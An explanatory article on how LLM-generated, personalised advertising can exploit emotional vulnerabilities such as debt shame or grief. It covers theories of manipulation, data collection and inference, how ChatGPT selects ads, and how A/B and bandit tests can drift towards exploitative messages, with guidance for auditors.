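# AI-generated marketing that targets emotional vulnerabilities: how it works, how to detect it and how to limit it

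## What emotionally targeted AI marketing is, and when an appeal becomes exploitation

Emotionally targeted AI marketing is advertising in which software uses what a company knows or guesses about people's feelings to decide what a message says, when to send it or who receives it. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to write and converse in ordinary language, writes the messages. The guesses come from profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer a person's traits, state or likely behaviour.

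Marketers' interest in targeting people when they are emotionally vulnerable predates AI-generated marketing. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) describes a marketing study that purported to show that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised sellers of beauty products to concentrate on such "prime vulnerability moments". Calo then imagined a man trying not to snack between meals, whose phone buzzes with an offer from the nearest doughnut shop just as his willpower gives out. In 2017, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum recount in *Online Manipulation* (2019), an Australian newspaper obtained a leaked Facebook document on how the company could work out, in real time, when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook replied that the analysis helped marketers understand how people express themselves and was not used to target ads.

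### Who takes part, and what the language model changes

An advertiser pays for the campaign and wants the sale. A data broker gathers personal data from many sources and sells it to companies that have had no contact with that person. The platform, which may be a social network, a search engine or an app, sells the advertising space, and its delivery algorithm determines which users see which advertisement. A model provider supplies the LLM. The recipient sees the finished message and usually the name of only one of these parties.

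Some companies now play several of these parts at once. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares what the makers of AI assistants said about advertising as of May 2026. OpenAI placed labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its Free and Go plans. Microsoft's Copilot chose ads based on the whole conversation in a session, and Meta said it might use people's exchanges with its AI to personalise ads across its other services. Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would carry no ads. Depending on the assistant, what someone says about a bereavement may therefore also reach an advertising system.

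LLMs mainly change advertising by making each extra version of an advert cheaper to write, which pushes advertisers towards smaller audiences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copywriter charges £200 for a version that earns an extra two pence per reader because it fits its readers better than the standard text. The version needs 10,000 readers to cover its cost, so it has to be about something that 10,000 people have in common. If an LLM produces the version for a tenth of a penny, one reader is enough, and the text can be based on something true of that reader alone.

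An advertiser doesn't need a separate model for each customer. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that a system can include a person's preferences and past interactions in the model's input without any retraining. Personalised persuasion, which means fitting a message's content to what the sender knows or infers about its recipient, then costs little more than sending everyone the same message. The sender can also produce many versions of a message, compare them and keep the ones that sell.

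### Emotional vulnerability

An emotional vulnerability is a lasting trait or passing state, such as grief, loneliness, shame or fear about money, that makes a person easier to sway against their own interest. A trait might be a tendency to worry about money whatever one's bank balance, while a state might be grief in the weeks after a funeral. External situations also matter, such as rent coming due, a marriage ending or a letter arriving from the hospital. In practice these combine, as when a habitual worrier has rent due after a bad day at work.

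Consumer protection has traditionally focused on vulnerable groups. European law, for instance, names age, infirmity and credulity as sources of vulnerability. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) argues that this approach fails online because it looks only at the consumer, while the vulnerability comes largely from how the service is designed. The company behind an app records what users do, tests different versions side by side, keeps whatever works and repeats the process, which amounts to a constant search for users' weak points. The search improves the longer someone uses the app, since each visit adds data and the company can build trust it doesn't deserve. In one of the paper's examples, the maker of the phone game Pokémon Go can change which creatures hatch from virtual eggs, watch how this affects sales of the incubators that hatch them,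 and then announce a limited event with discounted incubators.

Helberger and colleagues call the resulting condition "digital vulnerability". It can affect anyone who deals with a system able to learn when and how that person gives way. The claim is more modest than it sounds, because they distinguish potential from actual vulnerability, following the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie and her co-authors. A widower who copes well for most of the year is potentially vulnerable, and he may become actually vulnerable on the anniversary of his spouse's death. A company that stores the date without using it has not yet exploited him, but Helberger and colleagues would already ask whether it should be building such profiles.

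The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) finds that vulnerability increasingly affects most consumers, if not all. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, agree that the line between ordinary and vulnerable consumers has blurred, but they warn that treating everyone as vulnerable would leave the concept with no legal use. Apple, TikTok and Temu were among the companies that gave their project support or input, and such companies might well prefer a narrow concept, but the objection is a good one. Helberger and colleagues answer much of it by stressing that people differ in how exposed they are and in how well they can defend themselves. They also infer what these systems make possible from how they work, and how often it happens is a separate, empirical question. The useful unit for a reviewer is one person facing one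 message at one time, and membership of a group is only a warning sign.

### What makes an influence wrongful

A workable definition of exploitation is using a person's vulnerability to get a decision that, without it, they would probably not make or would regret. Knowing about the vulnerability is not wrong in itself, since a doctor, a priest and a lender may all know that the same man is frightened. Calo asked how placing impulse buys by the till differs from texting people an offer when they are at their most impulsive, and complained that the literature had no rigorous answer. Nine years later, Brenncke (2023), in *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law*, still found it unclear when an online design exploits consumers, although European policymakers had begun to regulate the practice. Most of the careful thinking concerns the related idea of manipulation.

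Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manager who wants her sales staff to stay late can persuade them by openly offering reasons or overtime pay, or coerce them by leaving them only one acceptable option. In both cases, the staff know what is happening and make their own decisions. Manipulation deprives people of that by steering them in ways they are unaware of. The Facebook document fits this account well, because few teenagers would know why they were shown a particular ad at a particular moment.

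But some hidden influence takes advantage of no one. In an example from Susser and colleagues, your friends know that you love martinis, that you worry about your weight and that you agree you should not drink tonight. They quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. By Susser and colleagues' definition, you have a complaint, because your friends took part of the decision away from you. That may be right, but it would be odd to say that your friends exploited you.

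Cases where the influence is not hidden are harder for this account. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, repeats a story by the philosopher Moti Gorin about two colleagues competing for a promotion. One is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of why. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an expert in online targeting who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows precisely how and why they reach her, but begins to doubt her decision anyway.

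Susser and colleagues reply that open temptation of this kind is coercion if the target cannot resist it. If she can resist and gives in anyway, she has acted for bad reasons, but the choice is still hers. This reply preserves the definition, but it does not excuse the scheming colleague, who looked for a weakness and used it.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether a salesman manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer was. The natural remedy would then be to educate customers and leave salesmen alone. Part of this objection fails because Susser and colleagues propose judging practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, whether or not they work on a given customer. This approach suits regulators, who can examine a campaign plan without having to know what a customer was thinking.

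On older accounts, manipulation is wrong because of what it does to reasoning. Allen Wood, a philosopher quoted by Susser and colleagues, holds that it circumvents or subverts rational decision-making. Robert Noggle develops this idea with three "levers": belief, desire and emotion. Beliefs ought to be true, desires ought to aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions ought to suit the situation. A manipulator moves one of the three away from its standard. This account covers open appeals as well as hidden ones, and a reviewer can apply it to a frightening advertisement by asking whether there is anything to be frightened of.

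Yet a person can be exploited while reasoning well. Suppose a mother's boiler fails in January, with a baby in the house. A lender truthfully tells her that it is the only one that will lend her the money tonight, at a ruinous rate. She thinks clearly, sees that she has no better option and signs. Influence can also work with little thought and do no harm, as when a cafeteria gets people to eat fruit by putting it at eye level.

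Klenk's own proposal is similar to these accounts. He holds that a person manipulates someone when they aim to get them to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method shows them any reasons for it. Klenk calls this careless influence. It describes much of automated marketing, where a company keeps whichever message sells and has no interest in whether it informs. But Klenk accepts that parents coaxing small children also fit the definition, and he leaves open whether a given case of manipulation is wrong, which is the question a reviewer has to settle.

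Calo's account of market manipulation starts from the profit motive. The term comes from Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that if people err in predictable ways, firms will profit from those errors, and a firm that declines to do so may lose out to rivals that do. Calo sums this up as "nudging for profit". A nudge changes how a choice is presented in a way that shifts behaviour without removing any option. He adds that digital firms can find, and even trigger, a particular person's frailties, and can reach that person at any hour. In a passage quoted by Susser and colleagues, he says we should worry when such power is combined with "divergent interests".

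Profit from a bias is too broad a criterion for exploitation because it includes $9.99 pricing, the standard example of market manipulation, which few people worry about. The criterion is also too narrow. A charity that works through a list of recently bereaved people and presses them for gifts they cannot afford exploits them, even though it makes no profit in the ordinary sense. The divergence of interests is the part of the criterion worth keeping.

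### The case for emotional advertising

Most advertising appeals to emotion, so a rule against emotional appeals would ban most of it. Insurers sell peace of mind, and holiday companies appeal to longing. Emotion is also part of how people decide well. Susser and colleagues, who are severe critics of manipulation, say that autonomous people deliberate with their emotions and commitments as well as their beliefs, and Klenk observes that we often have good reason for feelings we never reflect on.

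Graphic warnings on cigarette packets work through fear and disgust, and stop-smoking advertisements may too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government must explain the psychology of such warnings to avoid manipulating smokers. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because anyone can tell roughly why the pictures are there and how they are meant to work. But they add that if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the same warnings to move people from smoking to drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

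A charity appeal with a photograph of a hungry child is legitimate for similar reasons. Pity is a fitting response to the facts, the purpose is clear, and a donor who gives £20 loses money but acts on something they care about. "Interest" has to include what people value, because otherwise every gift would count as a loss.

An appeal tailored to a person's weakness can still help them. Gârbacea, who lists psychological manipulation among the dangers of personalised models, also argues that health communication ought to adapt to a patient's literacy and culture. Similarly, a free debt-advice service might learn which people feel too ashamed to open their bank letters, and write to them about shame because they respond to nothing else. The service would be targeting a vulnerability it had inferred, and Susser and colleagues could fairly criticise it for concealing how it found these people.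 But if the advice is good, calling the service benefits the person, so the appeal is not exploitation.

### Four questions for a reviewer

No single account sorts all these cases. Each does pick out something that a reviewer can look for, and together they yield four questions.

1. Did the sender know of a vulnerability, or infer one? Software counts here. If a delivery algorithm finds the lonely because the lonely click, the inference has happened even though nobody typed the word.
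2. Did the sender fit the message to it, by wording, timing or choice of recipient? The doughnut offer could be quite ordinary in its wording and still fit its victim to the minute.
3. Does the decision go against the person's interest, as that person would see it on a calmer day? This is Calo's divergence of interests, and it separates the debt adviser from the doughnut shop.
4. Could the person notice what was going on, and resist it? Susser and colleagues supply the first half and Zaire the second, since she noticed everything and it did not protect her.

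The first two questions address whether someone used a weakness. Without a bad answer to the third, the campaign may intrude on privacy or autonomy, but it is hardly exploitation. The fourth helps determine how serious the case is. An open appeal that people can easily ignore is less serious than one they cannot see or cannot refuse, though openness alone does not excuse an appeal. All four can be answered by degree, and a reviewer can apply them to a campaign without proving what any one customer thought or felt.

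In an invented example, an online lender wants to compare two messages for the same instalment loan. Message A reads: "Borrow £1,000 over 12 months at 39% APR. Repay about £1,190 in total." (APR, the annual percentage rate, is the yearly cost of a loan.) Message B reads: "Tired of hiding it? Clear what you owe and look people in the eye again. Nobody has to know." An LLM wrote B after the lender asked for a message that would appeal to people embarrassed by debt. The platform shows it to users whose late-night searches suggest they feel that way.

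Message A gives little cause for concern when it is sent to adults in general, because the lender has not inferred a weakness or tailored the message to one. The loan may still be a bad idea for some who take it, but they have the figure they need to judge that and are not rushed into deciding.

For message B, the answer to the first two questions is plainly yes. The third depends on the borrower. Someone who uses the loan to pay off a credit card at 25% ends up worse off, and the shame returns in a month or two, while someone escaping a loan at 80% may have made a good decision because of message B. The lender's credit checks should show which kind of borrower the message mostly attracts. Recipients can notice that a lender is advertising to them, but not that software picked them out for their shame. The message is also hard to resist because it omits the rate, which is the best reason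 to hesitate, and "Nobody has to know" discourages them from talking to a friend who might ask about it. If most people who respond are like the credit-card borrower, the message is exploitative.

The verdict on each message can change even if its wording doesn't. The case against message B would be much weaker if it appeared on a billboard, because it would address a common feeling without targeting anyone in particular. Message A could be worse if the lender sent it only to people whose rent payment had bounced the day before, yet a reviewer who read only the text would approve it. Susser and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the ride-hailing company Uber times its prompts to keep driving to the days when a driver's bills are due. They conclude that manipulation would be a worry if the driver could not see the mechanism.

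## How a tailored appeal is produced, from personal data to finished message

Message B is produced and delivered in six stages. Someone collects signals about people, software infers a trait or state from those signals, someone picks an emotional angle, a model writes variants (competing versions of the message), a screening step removes some of them, and the delivery algorithm decides who sees the rest. The lender may handle only the middle stages itself. The platform holds the records of late-night searches and the list of people who saw the message, so an auditor who asks only the lender for documents will get the wording and little else.

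### Collecting signals

Browsing and purchase data are the oldest inputs. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* points out that people state what they want at that moment in a search query, though in compressed form. Social networks rely more on behaviour, including purchases that shops report to them through tracking code. Neither source usually records what a person feels. Someone who searches for a loan at two in the morning may be ashamed of their debt, but they may also have a broken boiler or be on a break from a night shift.

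How much software can guess about a person depends partly on how much detail the company stores. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), heard in a call for views that a company could lower the risk of inferring something sensitive by using the category "car accessories and parts" instead of "Ford Focus headlamp". The lender could likewise keep "personal finance" and discard the exact question. An auditor can check the event log, which lists each signal with its source and time, to see whether the company stored the category or the exact question.

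Marketers can buy segments from data brokers, in which someone else has already guessed who is vulnerable. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a checklist from the European consumer federation BEUC, reports that companies trade consumer profiles sorted by thousands of keywords, including "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". BEUC campaigns against the practice, but labels like these need little interpretation. The purchase should leave a clear record in the form of an invoice naming the segment. The evidence behind the label is harder to get, because the buyer may never learn what put a given person on the list.

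People can tell a chatbot directly how they feel. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jake Teeny observes that people often write to a chatbot as if to a confidant, and that it could prompt them to reveal something useful for targeting. A man who explains to a chatbot why he can't tell his wife about a credit card reveals the topic, the feeling and the reason in one message. Privacy International warned about chat logs in *From chatbots to adbots* (2024), when OpenAI was still saying it had no interest in putting ads into ChatGPT. It advised readers not to take that at face value, and the ads arrived less than fifteen months later.

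Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and ads, and said that more than a billion people use Meta AI each month. In November 2026 a Japanese government working group reported that Meta was using the chats of users aged 18 and over for advertising, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (2026). The revised privacy policy covers prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback, as well as what other people tell the assistant about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. A daughter who asks Meta AI how to comfort her widowed father may therefore add to Meta's information about him.

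In June 2026, Meta said it would use people's activity on other companies' sites and apps, which it already used for advertising, to shape its feeds and its assistant's replies (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Users can switch off this personalisation, but Meta still collects the data. According to Swipe Insight's *Meta Uses AI Interactions to Personalize Ads and Content Recommendations* (2025), Meta does not use sensitive topics from AI chats for ads. How much this protects users depends on what counts as sensitive. European law's list of specially protected data includes health and religion but not debt, and it covers loneliness only when it amounts to a health problem.

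Some chat data also leaks. Researchers at the Spanish institute IMDEA found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to outside trackers, and that rejecting cookies left 80.8% of third-party services active (reported in Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). A chat title often sums up the conversation in a few words.

### Inferring a trait or state

Advertising firms make large claims about this stage. The BBC's *Will AI mean better adverts or 'creepy slop'?* describes how the agency Cheil UK and the start-up Spotlight use LLMs to infer someone's personality from public posts, search history and "most importantly, what people enter into ChatGPT". Cheil's chief executive, Chris Camacho, who is selling the service, says such systems can build up a picture of whether people are happy or sad, or what they are going through. OpenAI says that advertisers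 have no access to chats, and an auditor ought to ask how Cheil would obtain them, because the BBC does not explain this.

In studies, language models have inferred personality from people's writing with only modest accuracy. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz, in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2024), gave two OpenAI models people's Facebook status updates and compared the models' estimates with the same people's personality questionnaires. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow a bell curve, software with that accuracy would place about 59 people in 100 in the correct half of the population on a trait such as anxiety, compared with 50 by chance. These figures come from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

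In a second 2024 study, with Moran Cerf, they had a chatbot talk to people directly. The correlation was about 0.22 when the conversation stayed natural and about 0.44 when the researchers told the chatbot to draw out information about personality. By the same arithmetic, correct guesses rise from 57 in 100 to 65. A reviewer should therefore check whether a marketing chatbot asks personal questions that the sale doesn't require.

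A person's circumstances seem easier to infer than their character. Robin Staab and colleagues found in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that GPT-4's first guess at facts such as location, age and income from Reddit comments was right about 85% of the time. Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) used Facebook posts to predict depression diagnoses in medical records. Given one patient with a diagnosis and one without, their software ranked the pair correctly 69% of the time. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that circumstances would be easier to infer, since people mention their town and job far more often than their temperament.

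Even a fairly accurate system wrongly flags many people when the emotional state it looks for is rare. In an invented example, 500 of a platform's 10,000 users are ashamed of their debts. The software finds 400 of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 9,500 users, or 950 people. Of the 1,350 people who get the message aimed at that shame, about 70% don't feel ashamed of their debts.

Most of those 950 people will scroll past the advert, but a partner may see it on a shared tablet and wonder what the debt is. The label may also stay on file, and BEUC warns that companies can use such profiles to show people different offers and prices, or to exclude them altogether. The 400 people whom the software identified correctly still get an appeal built on their shame, so a high error rate does not excuse the campaign. The campaign can still make money despite the errors, because a wasted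 message costs almost nothing.

The record to ask for at this stage is each person's score or label, along with the name and version of the model that produced it and the signals it used, though the advertiser may not have this record. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) advises organisations to find out which inferences influence the selection of their ads, because systems may combine chats, behaviour and other signals to infer things that people never disclosed and wouldn't expect anyone to work out.

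### Choosing an angle and writing the variants

A marketer who knows that someone is embarrassed by debt still has to choose what to say to them. The lender could have offered a lower monthly payment or a clear repayment plan. It instead offered relief from the embarrassment itself, and most of the objection to message B comes from that choice. Often a person makes the choice in a meeting or in the instructions to the model. Sometimes nobody quite makes it, because software tries several angles and keeps whichever sells, as the next section explains. The records of this stage are the creative brief, the instructions and the model's version number. If the brief names a painful feeling to press on, a reviewer can answer two of their questions from it.

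Most research has fitted messages to one personality trait at a time, according to Teeny, who outlined the field with Matz. An LLM could fit a message to several traits at once, such as a tendency to expect the worst and a strong wish to prevent harm. Teeny adds that too close a fit can put people off. Tailoring can also change an advert's presentation without changing its argument, so a reviewer could read every sentence and find nothing to object to. Cheil's system, for example, copies the tone, phrasing and pace of a person's writing, and picks music and colours to suit an introvert or an extrovert.

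The large platforms now automate much of the writing. Meta and Google have offered advertisers generated text since 2023, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to let brands fully automate ad creation by the end of 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced tools for making ChatGPT ads from a few prompts and connections to the shop software Shopify and the marketing software HubSpot, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A month later, it added an option that lets it change headlines, resize images, replace the destination link or translate the text, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

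That still falls short of a new advert for every reader. Teeny thought in May 2026 that AI was more useful for choosing whom to target than for personalising what they read, although the BBC reports that brands in insurance, banking and other sectors already use personality-driven ads. A more immediate problem for an auditor is that the text a lender approved may differ from the text a borrower saw. A proper record includes every version, its time, and the person or system that changed it.

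### Screening the variants

A company can use software to score its variants before any customer sees one. Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, built such a scorer for ads placed inside a chatbot's answers. They first described a personality to an LLM and asked how likely that person was to click. The descriptions changed the model's prose but barely affected its scores (correlations were below 0.12), which mostly reflected the quality of the writing.

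So they put personality in by arithmetic. An LLM rates each ad from 1 to 5 on six features: relevance, copy quality, novelty, credibility, urgency and warmth. The starting score is copy quality times relevance, divided by five. For each of 30 simulated readers, the program then computes

score = starting score × (1 + 0.5 × *m*)

where *m*, a number between −1 and 1, measures how well the ad's features suit that reader's personality. An ad with 4 for copy and 4 for relevance starts at 3.2. It rises to 4.16 for a reader whose *m* is 0.6 and falls to 2.24 for one whose *m* is −0.6. The average over all 30 readers then serves to train a smaller model, which can rank any number of drafts. Five human judges agreed with its choice between two ads in 86% of comparisons.

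Turner-Smith and colleagues average across readers, so their scorer rates ads by how well they suit people in general. An advertiser who skipped the averaging would have a tool for matching drafts to personalities, but it would be based on the researchers' assumptions about who responds to what rather than on real clicks. The four final measures are relevance, coherence, effectiveness as an ad and likelihood of a click. A draft that played on shame could score well on all four, because none of them measures whether the reader would be better off.

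Screening for legality and platform policy is a separate job, and both kinds of screening should leave a list of rejected drafts with reasons. These records can show what the sender knew. If the lender's staff rejected three versions as too cruel and kept message B, they understood what sort of appeal they were making.

### Delivery, and how ChatGPT chooses an advert

The platform handles the final stage. According to Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026), ChatGPT, Copilot and the AI answers in Google Search carried ads as of 6 December 2026, while Google's Gemini app and Perplexity did not. OpenAI has described ChatGPT's advertising in some detail. Its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that the advertising has expanded to 89 countries and drawn more than 100,000 advertisers since its launch in February 2026.

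An advertiser uploads the ad, sets a budget and a maximum bid, and can add "context hints" about the conversations where the product might be relevant. The rest happens on OpenAI's side, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the order of events:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, and uses them to find ads that might match.
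2. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that it reads intent across several turns of the conversation.
3. Filters check eligibility, relevance, likely engagement, targeting, policy and budget.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A last check can hold back an ad that is inappropriate or too late to display, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

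OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the textbook version, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a bank bids $4 a click with a relevance score of 0.5, for a result of 2.0, and the lender bids $3 with a score of 0.9, for 2.7. The lender wins and pays about $2.22 a click, the bid at which it would match the bank's 2.0. An advertiser whose ad closely fits the conversation can therefore beat a higher bidder and pay less, whether the ad fits the person's needs or their distress.

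ChatGPT's labelled ads run on separate systems and do not influence its answers, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers get totals such as views and clicks, but never the chats. The ad system still draws on the conversation, and when a user has personalisation on, it can also draw on past chats and ChatGPT's memory of them. Personalised ads were not part of the initial launch in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

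OpenAI bars ads near sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics". Debt isn't among its examples, and lenders who pass OpenAI's checks may be able to advertise. The rule governs where an ad appears, and OpenAI refers only to "select signals" when describing its use of past chats, so it is unclear whether a conversation about a bereavement could influence an ad shown beside a recipe a week later. The rule also depends on software inferring that a conversation is sensitive, and the software will sometimes be wrong. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions how a model could reliably identify the sensitive ones among billions of highly personal queries.

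People can also bypass the separation by giving information to advertisers themselves. OpenAI is testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks on an ad talk to a chatbot that the business sponsors. OpenAI says that when a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only what the user sends it directly. A borrower who explains their whole situation to a lender's agent has therefore shared it with the lender.

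An advertiser's records of a ChatGPT campaign cover only impressions, clicks, spending and conversions (purchases or sign-ups that follow an ad), so an auditor can't use them to learn why a particular person saw the ad. ChatGPT users can open a history of the ads they have seen and the topics behind them, but OpenAI removes deleted ad data from its servers within 30 days, so a complainant should take screenshots first. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that some campaigns now also pass through buying software from Magnite and PubMatic, which gives an auditor another company to ask. The candidate ads, their scores and the reason for the final choice remain with OpenAI.

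### Facebook and the moods of teenagers

People still argue about the Facebook document of 2017 because the delivery records are missing. *The Australian*, the newspaper that obtained it, described a 23-page paper that two of Facebook's Australian executives had prepared for a large bank. The paper covered 6.4 million young people, some only 14. Facebook first apologised and promised an investigation, then called the newspaper's premise misleading. It denied using the analysis to target ads, and said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state and that the data was anonymous and aggregated. It conceded that the research had bypassed its usual review.

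Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could identify when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless and shared that information with advertisers. In her example, a girl deletes a selfie, and an advertiser takes that as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta replied that her testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

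Facebook confirmed in a statement that it analysed how young people expressed their feelings, so some version of the inference was possible. The document and the bank it was meant for also make it fairly clear that someone prepared a pitch. Wynn-Williams and Meta disagree about whether Facebook ever delivered ads on this basis. Her account deserves to be taken seriously because she worked there at the time, but no published campaign log shows who is right.

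Facebook's point about aggregated data is weaker than it sounds, because an advertiser can time ads to a group's moods without data on any individual. According to *The Australian*, the document also described how young people's moods changed over the week, with confidence-building from Monday to Thursday and showing off achievements at the weekend. The more serious allegation, about the girl and her selfie, would require a signal from one person and an ad shown in response. The evidence for or against it would be in Meta's delivery logs, if Meta kept them.

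## How the messages are tested: A/B tests, adaptive tests and training on clicks

A lender with two drafts of a message can show both to real people, count who responds to each and keep the more successful one. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 such tests a year. A Facebook employee once told the marketing researcher Dr Hardisty that every user is in about ten experiments at any moment, according to UBC Sauder, the business school of the University of British Columbia.

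Testing can lead a company to exploit people without anyone there deciding to. Suppose the lender shows messages A and B to a general audience in which 5% of users are in financial distress, and nobody has told the software who they are. Message A states the rate and the total to repay, and 1% of all users click on it. Message B promises relief from shame, which puts some people off. Only 0.95% of users who aren't in distress click on it, but 4% of those in distress do.

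### A/B tests and the lender's numbers

An A/B test is an experiment that assigns people to different variants at random and compares their behaviour. The lender would run one like this:

1. It chooses an outcome to measure. It picks clicks, because far fewer people go on to take out a loan, and a rare outcome needs a much bigger test.
2. Software assigns each user at random to one of two groups, called arms. Each arm then contains roughly the same share of every kind of person, including people in distress.
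3. Users in one arm see message A, users in the other see message B, and the software counts the clicks.
4. An analyst compares the two click rates and works out whether chance could explain the gap.

With 160,000 users in each arm, A should get about 1,600 clicks and B about 1,764. Chance typically shifts the difference between them by about 58 clicks, roughly the square root of the total number of clicks. The difference of 164 is 2.8 times as large. Analysts conventionally accept anything above 1.96 times, which chance alone produces in one test out of twenty, so the lender declares B the winner.

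The lender should work out the size of the test before it starts. Kohavi and colleagues give a standard rule, which for click rates becomes

*n* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *n* is the number of users in each arm, *p* is the average click rate and *d* is the difference the lender wants to be able to detect. The 16 is a rounded form of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the threshold above, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Because *d* is squared, a difference half as large needs a test four times as big.

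| Group | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1.00% | 1.10% | about 158,000 |
| Users in distress (5%) | 1.00% | 4.00% | about 430 of them, or 8,700 users in all |
| Everyone else (95%) | 1.00% | 0.95% | about 618,000 of them, or 650,000 users in all |

B wins only because of the people in distress, who are 5% of the audience but account for 18% of B's clicks. Everyone else slightly prefers A, but the lender would need a very large test to detect that preference, so it will probably conclude that B is simply the better message.

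Yet the effect on distressed users is much easier to detect than the overall gain. A test with 8,700 users in each arm would usually reveal it, if someone looked. A lender that waits for the overall result will have shown B to about 7,900 people in distress by then.

Comparing the messages among people in distress requires some record of who those people are, but the record doesn't have to be accurate. With the error rates from the earlier example about shame (four in five found, one in ten of the others wrongly flagged), the gap between the messages among the people flagged narrows to 1.00% versus 1.85%. About 23,000 users in each arm would still be enough to detect it. The lender should name the group before the test, though, because an analyst who checks twenty groups will find a statistically significant difference in about one of them by chance.

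A gap like this shows that the message's effect depends on distress, but not that the people who clicked ended up worse off. The lender needs its repayment and complaint records to check that. It could also use those records as a guardrail metric, a measure of harm that can rule out a variant even when it produces the most sales.

The lender's 10% gain, from 1.00% to 1.10%, is large for an A/B test. Kohavi and colleagues have reviewed thousands of experiments, many on the design of web pages, and say that gains are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. Changing a message's wording may have more effect than changing a button's colour, but an unusually large gain is a good reason to check which customers it came from.

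The size of the test also matters. A study in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported that rounding the corners of a button raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites, each with 1.9 to 2.8 million users, and measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them clearly different from zero. A very small test can produce a statistically significant result only when chance exaggerates the effect. An agency's claim that its emotional messages raise sales by half deserves the same suspicion, as does a campaigner's warning based on that claim.

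### Adaptive tests and models of who responds to what

In an ordinary A/B test, half the users get the worse message until the test ends. An adaptive test avoids some of this waste by sending more users to the best-performing variants while it runs. Engineers call this a bandit method, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines also has to learn which pays best without losing too much on the others. They use "exploitation" to mean choosing the current best option, so the word's appearance in a company's test plan is not evidence of wrongdoing.

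Thompson sampling is a common method. For each message, the software keeps a range of plausible click rates, which is wide at first and narrows as data comes in. When a user arrives, it draws one rate at random from each range and shows the message with the higher draw. Suppose that after 10,000 views each, A has 100 clicks and B has 110. The ranges still overlap a good deal, but B's draw will be higher for about three-quarters of the next users, so they will see B. If B stays ahead, its share of users climbs towards 100%.

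In an A/B test, somebody has to read the result and choose B, and that person could ask where the clicks came from. A bandit shifts the traffic automatically, so the lender's staff may never make that decision. Meta has long offered advertisers something similar. They submit several texts for one ad, and the system automatically tests them and favours those that engage people most, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

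The changing shares also make the results harder to audit. If B's share rises during the week before payday, when more people are short of money, B's total will look good partly because of the timing. Kohavi and colleagues describe a similar problem that the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, ran into by accident. A test of a donation box with rounded corners suggested a 15% drop, which the foundation's staff found hard to believe. An outside statistician noticed that a bug had made the share of data in one arm drift between 50% and 100%. A bandit changes the shares on purpose, so an auditor needs a log of each user's probability of receiving each message, as well as the totals.

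More elaborate systems learn which people respond to which messages. The software might record the hour, the type of phone and the pages a user has visited, and estimate a click rate for each message and each combination of these. For the lender, B may have a low click rate overall but a very high one among people who read about missed payments after midnight. The software will then send B to them and A to everyone else.

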